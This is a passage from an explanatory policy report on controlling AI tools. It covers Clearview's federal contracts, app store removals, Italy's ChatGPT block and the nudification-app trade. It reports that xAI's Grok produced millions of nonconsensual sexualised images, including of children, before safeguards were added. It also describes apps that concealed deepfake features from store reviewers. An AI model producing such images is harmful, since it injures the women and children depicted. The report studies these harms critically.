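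The settlement did not restrict federal agencies, and their purchases have grown. In September 2025, ICE's investigations branch signed a $9.2 million contract with Clearview, according to the Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *HSI*. The contract was worth more than half of Clearview's annual recurring revenue at the time, although ICE may pay it over several years. US Customs and Border Protection (CBP) started with smaller purchases of $30,000 and $15,000 for two Border Patrol sectors in June 2025, then agreed in February 2026 to pay $225,000 for 15 licences at its intelligence and targeting offices, according to Biometric Update's *CBP embeds Clearview AI into tactical targeting operations*.

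No federal law specifically restricts such purchases. The department's rules require a privacy assessment before a contractor's system handles personal data, but Biometric Update found no public sign that CBP had completed one for Clearview. FedScoop's *CBP to strengthen ‘tactical targeting,’ ‘counter-network analysis’ with Clearview AI* reports that some Democrats in Congress have proposed to ban ICE and CBP from using face recognition and require them to delete the data they have collected. The growth in contracts therefore isn't evidence that limits on buyers fail, because these buyers had hardly any.

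A seller may have better records than the agency that buys from it. In 2021 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that 13 of 14 agencies whose staff used outside face recognition systems did not know which systems their staff were using. More recently, the Bureau of Indian Affairs was already using Clearview months before it published notice of its plan to buy six accounts, according to Kimery (2026) in *Clearview AI operational at BIA months before new facial recognition procurement*.

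### Lawful use

The bureau's purchase is also a good example of the governments' case. It wants to use Clearview in cases involving missing and murdered Indigenous people, human trafficking and crimes against children. It estimates that some 4,200 cases of missing and murdered Indigenous people remain unsolved (Will, 2026, *Interior to use facial recognition AI for missing and murdered persons*). An investigator with a photo of an unidentified victim has few better options than searching the web for the same face. CBP says that staff investigate each match and that it takes no enforcement action on the basis of a match alone.

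ICE makes a similar argument for spyware. Lyons wrote that fentanyl traffickers and foreign terrorist organisations exploit encrypted platforms. Even with a warrant, police cannot read such messages in transit, so they need access to a phone at either end. Steven Bellovin and three other security researchers argued in *Lawful Hacking* (2014) that breaking into particular suspects' devices under a warrant is better than weakening encryption for everyone. That seems right, but police can hack phones only while the security flaws stay unfixed, which leaves everyone else with the same phone at risk.

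Critics mostly doubt that agencies will keep to the cases they cite. Canada's federal police said they used Clearview mainly to find and rescue child victims of online abuse, but the privacy commissioner's office could link only about 6 percent of their searches to identifying victims, and the police could not account for about 85 percent. A promise of lawful use also leaves people exposed to any use the law allows. In Italy, the parliamentary committee that oversees the intelligence services found the use of Graphite on three activists lawful, which the activists dispute.

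In the United States, Cooper Quintin of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, told CyberScoop that ICE's wording was so vague that the agency could decide it needed only an administrative subpoena, which it issues without a judge, to use spyware. ICE says it will follow the Constitution. A public rule requiring a judge's warrant for every use, with a yearly count of targets, would answer much of this objection without exposing any investigation. Lyons offered neither the rule nor the count in his letter.

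### Cities that banned face recognition

The most informative evidence on buyers comes from American cities that banned their own police from using face recognition. San Francisco did so in 2019 and Austin in 2020, but The Washington Post reported in 2024 that officers in both cities had asked neighbouring forces to run searches for them. San Francisco's police acknowledged at least five such searches, none of which produced a match. Austin's officers had received results from at least 13.

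These are clear cases of displacement, but there are few of them. New York's police, in a city with about ten times San Francisco's population, handled 9,850 requests for face comparisons in 2019. At the same rate per resident, San Francisco would have made about 1,000 a year, or more than 4,000 by the time of the Post's report. Even if officers hid 50 searches for each one they admitted, the ban would have prevented more than nine in ten of these searches. This comparison may overstate the ban's effect, since San Francisco's police had used the technology little before 2019 and might never have caught up with New York's.

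The city's elected supervisors wrote that ban, and the police could neither repeal it nor, like ICE, certify that their own purchases complied.

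## App store removals and national blocks

Purchasing rules can bind a police force, but not the millions of people who install apps on their own phones. Apple and Google come closest to controlling what those people can get, because their stores supply most phone apps outside China. Either company can remove an app worldwide within hours, without a court order or knowing who made it. Data protection regulators have also acted through the stores, and have sometimes ordered an AI company to stop serving a whole country.

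### How a removal works

Apple and Google review each app before they list it. A removal usually starts later, when a user, journalist, regulator or store employee notices that an app breaks the store's rules. Reviewers test the app, and the store suspends it or gives the developer a deadline to fix the problem. A suspended app disappears from search results, and new users can't download it. If a government requested the removal, the store normally hides the app only in that country.

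Outsiders can't tell how many complaints the stores receive or what share lead to a removal. The Office of Senator Ossoff's *Letter to Apple re Nudify Apps* (2026) asks Apple how many reports it had received in the past year and what it did about them.

Delisting an app usually has no effect on phones that already have it. The Tech Transparency Project's *How Apple and Google Make It Easy for Kids* (2026) reports that nudification apps still worked on the project's test phones after the stores removed them. Many AI photo apps send the picture to the developer's server and display the result, so an installed copy works for as long as the server runs. Google can also disable a harmful app on Android phones through Play Protect, the built-in scanner, and Apple can block an app installed from outside its store by canceling the certificate that the iPhone checks before opening it.

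Developers can also reach users again after a removal. Apple restored two of the apps it had removed in January 2026 once the developers fixed the problems, according to ForkLog's *Apple and Google Remove AI 'Undressing' Apps from Stores*. Developers who can't or won't fix an app can submit it again under a new name or from a new account, which costs $99 a year at Apple and $25 once at Google. They can also move the tool to a website that works in any phone's browser.

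Android phones, unlike iPhones in most countries, let their owners install an app file from a website after dismissing some warnings. Google announced in 2025 that it would require developers who distribute Android apps outside its store to verify their identity, beginning with four countries in 2026. That would make it harder for a banned developer to come back anonymously.

### Clearview's iPhone app

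In early 2020 Clearview bypassed the App Store and gave police officers its iPhone app through Apple's Enterprise Developer Program, which lets a company put in-house apps on its own employees' phones. BuzzFeed News reported that distributing the app to customers broke the programme's rules. Reporters had found the app on a public web page with instructions for authorising it, according to TechRadar's *Apple blocks Clearview AI facial recognition app for violating App Store policies*. Apple disabled Clearview's developer account and gave the company 14 days to respond.

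Apple had used the same power a year earlier against two much bigger companies. Facebook had used the programme to distribute an app that tracked teenagers' online habits, and Google had used it for an app that monitored iPhone activity. Apple blocked both companies' internal apps but let them run again within days (Meyer, 2019, *Apple Makes Nice With Google and Facebook*).

Cancelling a certificate can stop copies already on people's phones, so this was a stronger measure than an ordinary delisting. It still did little to Clearview, because the face index and search software ran on the company's own servers and customers could sign in through a web browser. Clearview's chief executive pointed out that the app was useless without an account. The company said that more than 600 police agencies had started using its service by January 2020, and in August it put the number at 2,400. Those are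 Clearview's own figures and probably include agencies that only tried the service, but they show no sign of a setback. Some officers presumably lost a convenient way to search from the street for a while.

### Consumer stalking apps

Stalkerware is software that one private person secretly installs on another's phone, often a partner's, to read messages and track the phone's location. It costs a few dollars a month and does some of what Pegasus does, but the buyer usually needs a few minutes with the unlocked phone.

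In 2019 Google removed seven apps for secretly tracking people from its store after the security company Avast reported them. People had installed them about 130,000 times in total. The next year Google banned apps that secretly track other adults but still allowed parents to monitor their children, so sellers could describe much the same product as a child monitor. Many sellers had never depended on the store. SpyFone's customers, for example, had to change an Android setting that blocks apps from unknown sources, and the company then told them how to hide the app from the phone's owner.

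The app stores couldn't stop SpyFone, so in September 2021 the US Federal Trade Commission banned the company and its chief executive, Scott Zuckerman, from offering or selling any surveillance app. It also ordered them to delete the data they had collected and warn the owners of the monitored phones. According to the commission's complaint, the company's security was so poor that a hacker obtained the personal data of about 2,200 people in 2018.

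The order names Zuckerman personally, so he can't escape it by starting a new company. Even so, TechCrunch reported in 2022 that freelance developers working for his company were running a similar operation called SpyTrac. In 2025 he asked the commission to lift the ban, and it refused that December. His request suggests that the ban was still limiting what he could do.

The security company Kaspersky publishes yearly counts of its users whose phones had stalkerware on them. The number fell from about 67,500 in 2019 to 32,700 in 2021 and was 31,000 in 2023. But most of the fall came before the SpyFone ban, and Kaspersky thought pandemic lockdowns had contributed, since people who live with their victim all day have less need of an app. The counts also cover only Kaspersky's customers, who change from year to year and, unlike many phone users, have security software. Two other stalkerware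 firms, LetMeSpy in 2023 and pcTattletale in 2024, shut down because hackers broke into their systems, not because of regulators. The breaches also exposed the people their customers had spied on.

### Nudification apps in the two big stores

Apple and Google both prohibit apps that undress people, yet the Tech Transparency Project, an American group that campaigns against abuses by technology companies, found dozens of them in each store in 2026. It published the first count in January, in *Nudify Apps Widely Available in Apple and Google App Stores*, and a second in April, in *Apple and Google Are Steering Users to Nudify Apps*. An October report tested what a 13-year-old could download. In each round, the researchers uploaded AI-generated pictures of fictional women and tried to undress them or put their faces on naked bodies.

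| Report | How the researchers searched | Apps found | Lifetime downloads | Lifetime revenue | Removals afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2026 | Terms such as "nudify", plus a list from the broadcaster CNBC | 47 at Apple and 55 at Google, 38 of them in both | 705 million | $117 million | 28 by Apple (27 by the project's count), 31 by Google |
| April 2026 | Top ten results for seven terms | 18 of 46 tested at Apple, 20 of 49 at Google | 483 million | $122 million | 15 by Apple, 7 by Google |
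| October 2026 | Top 15 results for 14 terms, from a 13-year-old's accounts | 135 across both stores | 5.5 billion | $3.9 billion | Some by both; no total published |

The download and revenue figures, from the analytics firm AppMagic, cover whole apps, many of which are general photo and video editors. DreamFace, which had more than 10 million downloads, also makes talking avatars and lip-sync videos. Bodiva, which offered templates specifically for removing clothes, had just over 10,000. So the totals greatly overstate the number of people who made fake nudes. But if only one in a hundred downloads from the January list led to a fake nude, that would still be about 7 million downloads.

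The project found 64 different apps in January and 135 in October, but the October search used more terms and looked further down the results, so the rise doesn't show that the problem doubled. The project also counts apps that put women in bikinis, which some developers argue is not sexual content. Repeating a fixed set of search terms every month would give a much better measure of whether removals work.

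Removals changed some of the apps that stayed. In January, DreamFace and RemakeFace could both produce topless images of a woman from a clothed photo, but when the researchers retested them for the April report, they produced only bikini pictures. Collart, another app from the January list, had also stopped producing nudes by March. These developers risked losing millions of ordinary users, much as Sandvine risked losing respectable telecoms customers when the Commerce Department listed it. Another developer, whose chatbot app ran on xAI's Grok model, said he had not known it could produce such images. He tightened the moderation settings, raised the age rating from 16 to 18 and renamed the app from "Uncensored AI — No Filter Chat" to "Chat AI - Simple AI".

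The supply of other apps remained large. Researchers at Cornell and Georgetown tested 155 face-swapping apps in the two stores and found that 109 could make nonconsensual nudes, according to Indicator's account of their working paper. Eric Zeng, one of the researchers, blamed AI models that weren't designed to prevent this use and a lack of precautions by developers and stores. When a capability is a side effect of ordinary image software, a store has to test what each app can do, because the app's description won't help much.

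Apple and Google have mostly acted when outsiders sent them a list of apps. After San Francisco's city attorney sent legal letters in July 2026, Apple removed more apps and warned four other developers, and Google removed the five Android apps the city attorney had cited, according to Digital Trends. Google also said it had already suspended hundreds of nudification apps. Both companies have a financial reason to be slow, since they take up to 30 percent of in-app purchases. Their share from the January apps would be as much as $35 million, though only part of that would come from nudification.

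Google and Apple have also made the apps harder to find. In April, searching for "nudify" or "undress" brought up working tools, and some searches also showed adverts for them. By October both stores blocked those terms, along with "deepnude" and "deepfake". The blocks resemble the closure of the booter section on HackForums, which had the longest-lasting effect of any action against booter sites. But the researchers still found plenty of the apps by searching for terms such as "AI video generator" and "face swap", which the stores can't block without hiding many legitimate apps.

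Some developers have since learned to hide the feature from the stores. In November 2026 WIRED reported on a network of more than 400 apps and websites that posed as language tutors, workout coaches or pet photo editors. According to Gangwar's *Nudify apps are hiding in plain sight* (2026), each app contacted a server that determined whether to show the harmless version or the deepfake generator. One apparent trigger was installing the app straight after clicking an explicit advert on Meta's platforms. Apple said the apps complied with its rules at review and the developers switched the content afterwards. Apple removed 19 of the apps, according to AppleInsider's *Hundreds of AI apps hid abusive deepfake tools from reviewers* (2026).

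A researcher who finds such an app through the store's search box would probably see only the harmless version, so counts like the Tech Transparency Project's would miss it. If the next count is lower, part of the drop may be due to apps that researchers failed to detect. Apple tightened its rules against hidden features in October, three days after the project asked it for comment, but reviewers can't enforce a rule against a feature they never see. Rechecking apps after approval, from an ordinary user's account and through the developer's own adverts, would help more.

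### Italy's block of ChatGPT

A national block can cover a website as well as an app. At the end of March 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italian users' data, saying the company had no legal basis for collecting personal data on a mass scale to train its models. OpenAI made ChatGPT unavailable in Italy from 1 April. Economists used the sudden loss of access to study what happens when people lose an AI tool but can still get around the block.

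In *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*, Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023) compared 1,786 programmers in Italy with 6,407 in Austria and France, using timestamped public activity on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. With a difference-in-differences method, they estimated the effect of Italy's ChatGPT ban on Italian users who listed an employer or other organisation. On each of the first two working days of the ban, these users' chance of publishing a release (a finished version of a program that others can install) fell by 1.2 percentage points, about half the average of 2.4 percent. The difference disappeared over the next three working days.

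That result was fragile, because the economists tested four measures of output in two groups of users and found a statistically significant fall only in releases by users with an affiliation. A year later they replaced the paper with *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2024), which covered more than 36,000 GitHub users, added Spain to the comparison group and compared the four working days before the block with the four after it. Italian programmers' overall output did not change significantly, but they were about a third less likely to close an "issue", GitHub's term for a reported bug or task. Programmers with newer accounts became about 10 percent more likely to record some output in the first two working days, and project owners accepted more of their code. The economists suggest this was because ChatGPT in early 2023 often produced code with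 errors that beginners could not recognise.

Both versions found that Italians looked for ways around the block. The economists used data from other EU countries to estimate how much Italians would have searched Google for VPNs without it. On the first working day of the block, actual searches were 52 points above that estimate, on an index where 100 is the peak for the period. The gap then shrank over three days and averaged 21 points for the week. Use of the Tor network rose by about 9 percent through its unlisted entry points, which are harder to block, but barely changed through its publicly listed ones.

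These figures show that people tried to get around the block, but not how many succeeded. Searches for VPNs would fade within days whether people had found one or given up. The economists had no daily data on actual VPN use, and only a small minority of people use Tor. Many programmers also did not need to get around the block, because other tools stayed available, including GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant built on OpenAI's technology.

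A longer study, *Beyond Code* (Bonabi, Bana and colleagues, 2025), found a larger effect. It followed 88,022 GitHub users in Italy, France and Portugal from eight weeks before the four-week block to four weeks after it. During the block, Italian developers' output fell by 6.4 percent and their use of new programming languages by 8.4 percent. When ChatGPT returned, activities such as reviewing other people's code rose by 9.6 percent. Less experienced developers lost the most output, the opposite of what Kreitmeir and Raschky had found.

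The two sets of findings could both be right if beginners did better without ChatGPT for a few days and worse over a month, but that seems unlikely. A fall of 6.4 percent is also large for a block that was so easy to get around. Suppose a quarter of Italian developers used ChatGPT and it raised their output by a quarter. Cutting off all of them would lower total output by about 6 percent. So either ChatGPT was already very useful to many developers, or few of them got around the block, or the estimate includes the effect of something else that happened in Italy that spring. Bonabi and colleagues tested for VPN use and switching to other AI tools and concluded that neither had mattered much.

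The block got the authority much of what it wanted. In late April OpenAI published more information about its use of personal data, gave Europeans a form to object to the use of their data in training, and asked Italian users to confirm their age. The authority then let ChatGPT return. Clearview has ignored several European orders for years, but OpenAI wanted Italian customers, so losing access to one country for four weeks was enough to make it negotiate.

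### DeepSeek in Italy, South Korea and Germany

The Chinese company DeepSeek had less reason to cooperate. After its chatbot app became popular worldwide in late January 2025, Italy's data protection authority asked what data it collected and where it stored them. DeepSeek replied that it did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to it. By then the app had disappeared from Apple's and Google's Italian app stores. On 30 January the authority ordered DeepSeek to stop processing Italians' data. People who had installed the app could keep it, and journalists found that the website still worked on the day the app disappeared.

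South Korea's privacy regulator achieved more by negotiating. DeepSeek agreed to suspend new downloads from 15 February while it brought the service into line with Korean law. Existing users could continue, but the regulator advised them not to enter personal information. In April the regulator reported that DeepSeek had sent users' data to companies in China and the United States without their consent. It said the data included the text of users' prompts, which went to a Chinese cloud firm linked to ByteDance, TikTok's owner. DeepSeek revised its privacy policy, and downloads resumed on 28 April.

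Most of the decline in DeepSeek's use in South Korea came before the suspension. The analytics service Mobile Index estimated that the app had about 190,000 daily users there on 28 January and about 75,000 a week later, eleven days before the suspension. New installations had fallen even faster, from about 170,000 in a day to about 20,000, as the novelty wore off. Comparing January with March would therefore overstate the regulator's effect. A comparison with a similar country that left the app available would be more useful, but nobody seems to have published one.

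In May 2025 Berlin's data protection commissioner, Meike Kamp, asked DeepSeek to withdraw its app from German stores or stop unlawfully sending users' data to China. DeepSeek did neither, so in June she reported the app to Apple and Google as illegal content under the EU's Digital Services Act, which requires platforms to examine such reports promptly. Both stores have European offices and revenue, so this approach avoids the problem that stopped Hamburg's regulator from pursuing PimEyes. But the law leaves the first decision to the platform, and neither company announced a removal in the months that followed.

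Throughout these disputes, anyone could download DeepSeek's main model, R1, and smaller versions ran on a good home computer. Microsoft and Amazon also offered R1 on their own cloud services within days of its success. An Italian company could therefore keep using the model without sending its data to DeepSeek. That is a success for a privacy regulator, whose complaint concerned the data, but it would not have helped a regulator worried about what the model can do.

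### Whom a removal stops

Removals probably work best on people who would not have gone looking for the tool. Someone might install a face-swapping app as a joke and then discover that it can make fake nudes. If the store has removed the app, or its developer has disabled nude images, the idea may never occur to them. Such people may account for many of the fake nudes in schools, though nobody has published data on how pupils found the tools they used.

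Parental controls can restrict a phone to apps with a suitable age rating and require a parent to approve each download, but they don't reliably block nudification apps. With these controls on, a test Apple account could download 24 of the apps and a test Google account 51, according to Bot Mutiny's *Nudify Apps on Apple and Google Teen Accounts* (2026), a summary of The Guardian's report. The stores rely on what developers declare about their own apps, and many had declared theirs suitable for 13-year-olds, so a parent asked to approve a photo editor rated 13 has little reason to refuse.

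Stricter age ratings might protect children more than further removals. Stores could rate every app that can alter a photo of a real person's body as adult until its developer proved that it blocks nudity. Parental controls would then block apps with a hidden ability to create nude images as well as the obvious ones. Some harmless photo editors would also lose young users, and their developers would complain. Phones would still need a browser filter, because nudification websites work without an app.

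Adults who have already decided to use a tool are much harder to stop. A stalker who is willing to take a partner's phone, unlock it and change its security settings won't give up because the app is missing from Google's store. Police officers could reach Clearview through a browser, and an Italian programmer who relied on ChatGPT every day could get it back with a VPN. National blocks are weakest against frequent users like that programmer, because the tool saves them more time in a day than the few minutes a workaround takes.

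## Nudification tools: hosts, payments and bans

A nudification app removed from an app store often still has a website that offers the same service, and closing that website leaves well over a hundred others. Nudification tools have more independent suppliers than any other AI tool covered so far, which makes them the clearest test yet of whether anyone can restrain an AI capability that exists in many copies. Between 2024 and 2026, a city attorney, Meta, payment firms and several legislatures tried to restrict these tools, and researchers measured some of the results.

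### Why the tools are cheap to copy

The expensive part of a nudification tool is the underlying image model, which other companies have already paid to develop. Several developers have released open-weight image models trained on billions of captioned pictures from the web, some of them pornographic, so the models can draw people with or without clothes. A company that runs a model on its own servers can refuse a request or check each picture before showing it, but someone who runs a published model at home decides whether to keep those checks on.

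Small add-on files let people adapt a published model without retraining it, which would mean adjusting billions of numbers. An add-on leaves those numbers unchanged and stores a much smaller set, which the software combines with the originals. For a layer that is a grid of 1,000 by 1,000 numbers, the add-on might hold two grids of 1,000 by 16, or 32,000 numbers instead of a million. One add-on might teach a model to imitate watercolour, and another to draw a particular actress. Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt (2025) concluded in *Deepfakes on Demand* that ordinary people with a good home computer can make these files.

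Safeguards that developers add later don't help much. According to KQED, San Francisco's city attorney argued in a court complaint that earlier releases, and pornographic adaptations of them, keep circulating after a developer adds safeguards to a new one.

Nudified images come from commercial websites and from hobbyists. The websites run a model on uploaded photos and sell the resulting pictures to people with no technical skill. Hobbyists run the models at home and swap files and finished pictures on forums, often for free. They need little more than a place to exchange files.

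### How big the trade is

In a 2025 article for the publication Indicator, Lakatos and Mantzarlis examined 85 nudification websites and estimated the trade's turnover at about $36 million a year. They believe this is the first such estimate. *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole* (2026) also cites the figure.

The Institute for Strategic Dialogue's *Mapping the 'Nudify' Tools Ecosystem* (2026) gives the largest count of nudification websites' audience and quotes an early count by the network analysis company Graphika. 404 Media's *New Research Shows Deepfake Harassment Tools Spread on Social Media* describes a smaller count by the same institute. The Decoder's *San Francisco sues websites over non-consensual AI-generated deepfake porn* gives the figure from that city's lawsuit, and Indicator tracks a group of leading sites.

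| Who counted | Period | Sites | Audience |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graphika | One month in 2023 | 34 | 24 million visitors |
| San Francisco's city attorney | First half of 2024 | 16 | 200 million visits, or 33 million a month |
| Institute for Strategic Dialogue | 2025 | 31 | 21 million visits a month |
| Indicator | October 2025 | 10 | Just over 10 million visits |
| Institute for Strategic Dialogue | December 2025 to March 2026 | 181 | 40.1 million visitors a month |

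These figures don't show a trend. Some are for visitors and others are for visits, and adding up visitors across sites counts a person three times if they use three sites. The definitions also differ. The institute's 2026 count included face-swapping, clothes-changing and general image-editing sites that lacked safeguards. Its ten busiest sites had 161 million visits in three months, about five times the monthly traffic of Indicator's ten.

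Indicator's series comes closest to a like-for-like comparison. Traffic to the ten sites it tracks was 4 percent higher in October 2025 than six months earlier, even though during that time the largest deepfake pornography site closed, Meta sued an advertiser, the main library of add-on files banned those depicting real people, and the United States passed a law. Traffic might have grown faster without these events.

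### Who is harmed

Surveys give very different figures for how many children have been targets of deepfake nudes. Six percent of Americans aged 13 to 17 told Thorn, a child protection group, that they had been, according to the Online Journalism Awards. If that rate holds for all of the roughly 21 million Americans in that age group, about 1.3 million have been targeted. A UNICEF survey estimated the total at 1.2 million children across 11 countries, with one child in 25 affected where the rate was highest. In Spain, one in five young people told Save the Children that somebody had made such a picture of them while they were minors.

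Differences in how the questions were worded probably explain some of the variation between estimates. Hawkins and colleagues cite a British finding that 13 percent of teenagers had "experienced" an explicit deepfake, which could include seeing one. But even the low estimates imply several victims in an ordinary secondary school.

Nearly all of the targets are women and girls. The Oxford researchers labelled about 2,100 add-on files of identifiable people by hand, and 96 percent depicted women. Victims suffer distress, humiliation among people they know, and sometimes stalking, because the pictures often circulate with their names. On one forum, the institute's researchers found a user asking for pictures of a teacher so that she would lose her job.

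Private individuals now seem to be the main targets on some sites. Cui, Wu and Zhang (2026), in *From Celebrities to Anyone*, collected 24,105 fake sexual images and videos from an anonymous request board over 41 days in early 2026. Nearly 56 percent showed non-celebrities, compared with 4.7 percent in earlier research. Some of that difference comes from where researchers looked, since the best-studied earlier site allowed only celebrities. The request board had no such rule, and its users asked for non-celebrities about three times as often as for celebrities.

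### San Francisco's lawsuit

In August 2024 San Francisco's city attorney, David Chiu, sued the operators of 16 nudification sites under state and federal laws on deepfake, revenge and child pornography. Victims could rarely sue for themselves, because they couldn't tell from an image which site had made it. Fortune (2024) reported that the operators were in Estonia, Serbia, the United Kingdom and elsewhere.

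In mid-2025, Briver, a company that the city said had run two of the sites, accepted the first settlement, with a $100,000 penalty and a permanent injunction (Daily Journal's *San Francisco secures $100K settlement, injunction in deepfake pornography case* (2025)). The San Francisco City Attorney then counted ten sites that had gone offline or stopped serving California.

Chiu told Mantzarlis (2026), in *San Francisco's city attorney sued the operators of 22 AI nudifiers*, that the count was 11 by February 2026. The city had served eight defendants with the papers and settled with two. It expected to win by default against at least three more and was still trying to serve another.

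Eleven of the original 16 sites complied, which is a good rate for operators scattered across the world. The effect on use is harder to judge because nobody has published the sites' Californian traffic before and after, or the traffic to rival sites. Chiu said the sites had shut "at least in California", so some may still be available in other states and to Californians who use a VPN. A default judgment against an operator who never came to court may also be as hard to collect as the European fines on Clearview.

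### Hosting, and the end of MrDeepfakes

The many nudification websites share a few suppliers. The institute found that 104 of the 181 sites in its sample used Cloudflare to deliver or protect their pages, and another 28 used the hosting company Vercel. One registrar, Namecheap, sold 65 of the domain names. In the Indicator sample, 62 of 85 sites used Amazon or Cloudflare, and 53 let customers sign in with a Google account. The institute stresses that these companies may not know what the sites do.

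There are also fewer operators than sites. The institute closely examined 28 sites and found among them at least 12 groups of domains with signs of a common owner. An operator with several domains loses little when one goes down. Cloudflare and its peers could disrupt most of the trade for a while if they acted together, but the standard software that makes a site cheap to launch also makes it quick to move. Half of the seized booter sites returned, typically within a day.

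MrDeepfakes, the best-known site for sharing and commissioning fake pornography of famous women, closed in early May 2025 after a supplier withdrew. It had over 650,000 users. A notice on the site said that a "critical service provider" had ended its service for good and that the site had lost data. Nobody has publicly identified the provider. A week before the closure, the US House of Representatives had passed the Take It Down Act, which makes it a crime to publish such images, and the president had said he would sign it.

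To find out where the activity went, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks*, followed three other forums from November 2024 to September 2025. They estimated what each forum's section for fakes would have done without the two events by combining the forum's ordinary pornography sections, weighted to best match the fakes section's trend before the events. This method is called a synthetic control and is related to difference-in-differences.

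Activity rose above the estimate on all three sites. One forum's section for fakes had 737 extra posts a week, nearly half its average over the whole study, and 111 extra new or returning contributors. An anonymous request board had about 3,300 extra posts a week, roughly a third of its average. In a sample of 1,000 opening posts from that board, 86 percent asked for AI fakes of someone. On the third site, posts tagged as AI-generated rose by about 100 a week, but posts under two related tags did not change significantly.

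The authors conclude that the closure and the law moved the activity elsewhere. That is plausible, since MrDeepfakes itself opened a week after Reddit banned its deepfake forum in 2018. But the increases look too large to come from MrDeepfakes' former users alone. The site collected about 49,000 posts over seven years, or some 130 a week, while the three forums together gained more than 4,000 a week. Posts on different sites aren't equivalent, but that can't easily explain a thirtyfold gap.

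Better image and video tools probably account for much of the growth. They would have increased the number of fakes anyway, and would have had little effect on the ordinary pornography used for comparison. On the first forum, the rise also began in mid-March, weeks before either event, and the request board was offline for 11 days in April. So the study is good evidence that fakes remained easy to get, but weaker evidence that the closure caused the rise. It also can't rule out that activity would have grown even more if MrDeepfakes had stayed open.

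Existing videos also cause harm, not just new posts. MrDeepfakes kept a searchable library of videos under their targets' names. A woman whose videos are no longer there is better off, unless someone has copied them elsewhere.

### Advertising on Facebook and Instagram

In June 2025 Meta sued a Hong Kong company to stop it advertising nudification apps on Facebook and Instagram, and promised to crack down on such adverts generally. Indicator, which has repeatedly searched Meta's platforms for these adverts, found at least 9,156 between 10 September 2025 and its year-end review, and more than 25,000 in all of 2025. It later found at least 4,431 more that had appeared since 4 December.

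If the autumn search ended in early December, it found about 760 adverts a week, compared with roughly 440 a week earlier in the year. Indicator may have searched harder in the autumn, so the advertising may not have increased, but it is hard to see any effect of the lawsuit, which did nothing about other advertisers. Some of the later adverts led to services that attracted people but delivered no nudes, apparently because scammers had joined the trade.

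Display advertising brings the big sites only a small share of their visits. The institute found that 52 percent of the 161 million visits to the ten busiest sites it studied came from people who went straight to the address. Search engines supplied 25 percent, links on other websites 16 percent, social media under 4 percent and display advertising under 3 percent. Display advertising still brought 4.4 million visits in three months. Adverts also reach people who weren't looking for such a tool, so their share of first-time customers could be much higher than their share of visits.

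### Payment firms and the Civitai ban

Few booter customers were willing to switch to Bitcoin when PayPal withdrew, but nudification sites have found ways to avoid asking customers to handle cryptocurrency. On several sites the institute examined, customers see a familiar "pay by card" option, but an intermediary converts the payment into cryptocurrency, so the card company may not recognise the seller. Other sites take an in-app currency that people buy through Apple or Google.

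Pressure worked better on Civitai, an American company whose site lets people share image models and add-on files. Hawkins and colleagues counted 34,439 files tagged "Celebrity" on the site, with almost 15 million downloads between November 2022 and the end of 2024. The download count doesn't show how many fake nudes people made. Only about 15 percent of the files were tagged "sexy", and far fewer had an explicit tag, but uploaders had reason to avoid such tags because the site banned sexual pictures of real people. Many of the targets were minor internet personalities, including one with fewer than 10,000 followers.

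In May 2025 Civitai, which had investors and a legitimate business to protect, banned all files made to imitate real people, citing payment companies and new laws (404 Media's *Civitai Ban of Real People Content Deals Major Blow*). The Oxford Internet Institute said the policy would remove every file in its study. Biometric Update reported that Civitai's payment processor suspended its service around the same time. A second model-sharing site then restricted pornography and celebrity likenesses, also because of payment processors (404 Media's *Payment Processors Are Pushing AI Porn Off Its Biggest Platforms*).

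Users had begun saving the files before the ban took effect. They moved more than 5,000 of them to Hugging Face, a much larger host for all kinds of AI models, under names that concealed their purpose, according to 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People*. Laura Wagner and Eva Cetinic, two researchers at the University of Zurich, had found that Civitai deleted at least 50,000, so about a tenth had reappeared on Hugging Face within two months. These may well have included the most popular files, and people kept private copies of others.

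Hugging Face then took down some of the files that journalists reported to it and left others up, according to Transformer's *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn*. *It Takes a Forum* (2026) found that mentions of files and guides rose briefly in July and August 2025 on a forum where hobbyists trade such material, and suggests that some of this activity may have moved there from Civitai. In early 2026, Cui and colleagues checked the add-on files shared on the request board they studied and found that 63 percent no longer existed at the original source but could still be downloaded elsewhere.

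No one has measured how many pictures people made before and after the ban, so how much it reduced the total is unknown. It removed a free, searchable catalogue that a newcomer could find in a minute, and the replacements are harder to find. Experienced hobbyists lost much less. The catalogue of celebrities was never much use to someone who wanted to humiliate a classmate. That person now needs only one photo and a commercial website, which the ban did not affect.

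### Grok, a tool with one owner

Grok is the chatbot that the company xAI built into the social network X. In December 2025 it became able to edit pictures, and users began replying publicly to women's photos to ask Grok to undress them. Grok posted the results in the same thread. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated that Grok made 3 million sexualised images in 11 days, including 23,000 of children.

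On 9 January 2026 X limited the feature to paying users, and on 14 January it added safeguards against undressing people. The institute searched X for requests to change a woman's clothes or appearance and found 428,000 between November and the end of March. Most were posted between late December and 11 January, which implies at least 14,000 a day at the peak. The average fell to about 1,200 a day in February and 500 in March.

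Requests also fall when news coverage moves on, so counting the pictures Grok makes is the better measure. Fontana, Rahimzadeh and Zannettou (2026), in *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit*, sampled 2 million public conversations with Grok between 19 February and 27 March 2026. Grok made an image in about 50,000 of them, and about 1,500 of those (3 percent) produced a sexualised picture of a real person without consent. Nearly a quarter of the targets were private individuals. The institute's view that Grok seemed to have stopped complying was too optimistic.

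These 1,500 sampled conversations average about 40 a day. If the sample caught one conversation in a hundred, the true figure would be about 4,000 a day, or 1.5 percent of the January estimate. There would have been no fall only if the sample caught about one in 6,600, which would mean X's users held over 350 million public conversations with Grok every day. The two groups defined a sexualised image differently and neither had data on private use, but these limitations can't explain a fall this large.

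xAI could do in two weeks what years of pressure on nudification sites had not done, because every request passed through its own servers. It also had a great deal to lose. The European Commission had opened an investigation into X, and regulators and prosecutors elsewhere were taking an interest. The change could not recall what Grok had already made, and the institute still found sexualised pictures from December on X in late March. Some disappointed users presumably went to nudification sites, but nobody has counted them.

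### Removal duties and new crimes

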